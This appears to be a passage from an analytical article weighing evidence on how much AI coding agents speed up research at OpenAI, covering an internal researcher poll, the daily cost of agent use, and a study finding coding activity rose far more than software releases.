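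In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, Infobae reports. Researchers also said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of time saved, especially from people whose employer makes the product. METR considers similar polls at Anthropic very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

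The agents are also expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. An outside company paying those prices would need agents to replace 16 hours of labour per researcher per day to cover their cost, if labour costs $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled work on the NanoGPT contest. OpenAI itself pays less because it owns the models, and it may value faster research far more than the wages it saves.

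AI can save time on one stage of a project without speeding up or increasing the final output. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents cut the time needed to test experimental tools from several days to one. However, OpenAI's measures of research activity do not establish that science is advancing faster. In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) similarly found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

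If both increases applied to the same developers, each release would now involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3). The extra activity may have gone into larger or better releases, may be waiting for review, or may have produced code that nobody needed. The 30% rise in releases is still substantial, and it is much closer to what users receive than the 180% rise in coding activity. If people are not downloading more software, even the 30% may overstate the benefit to them.
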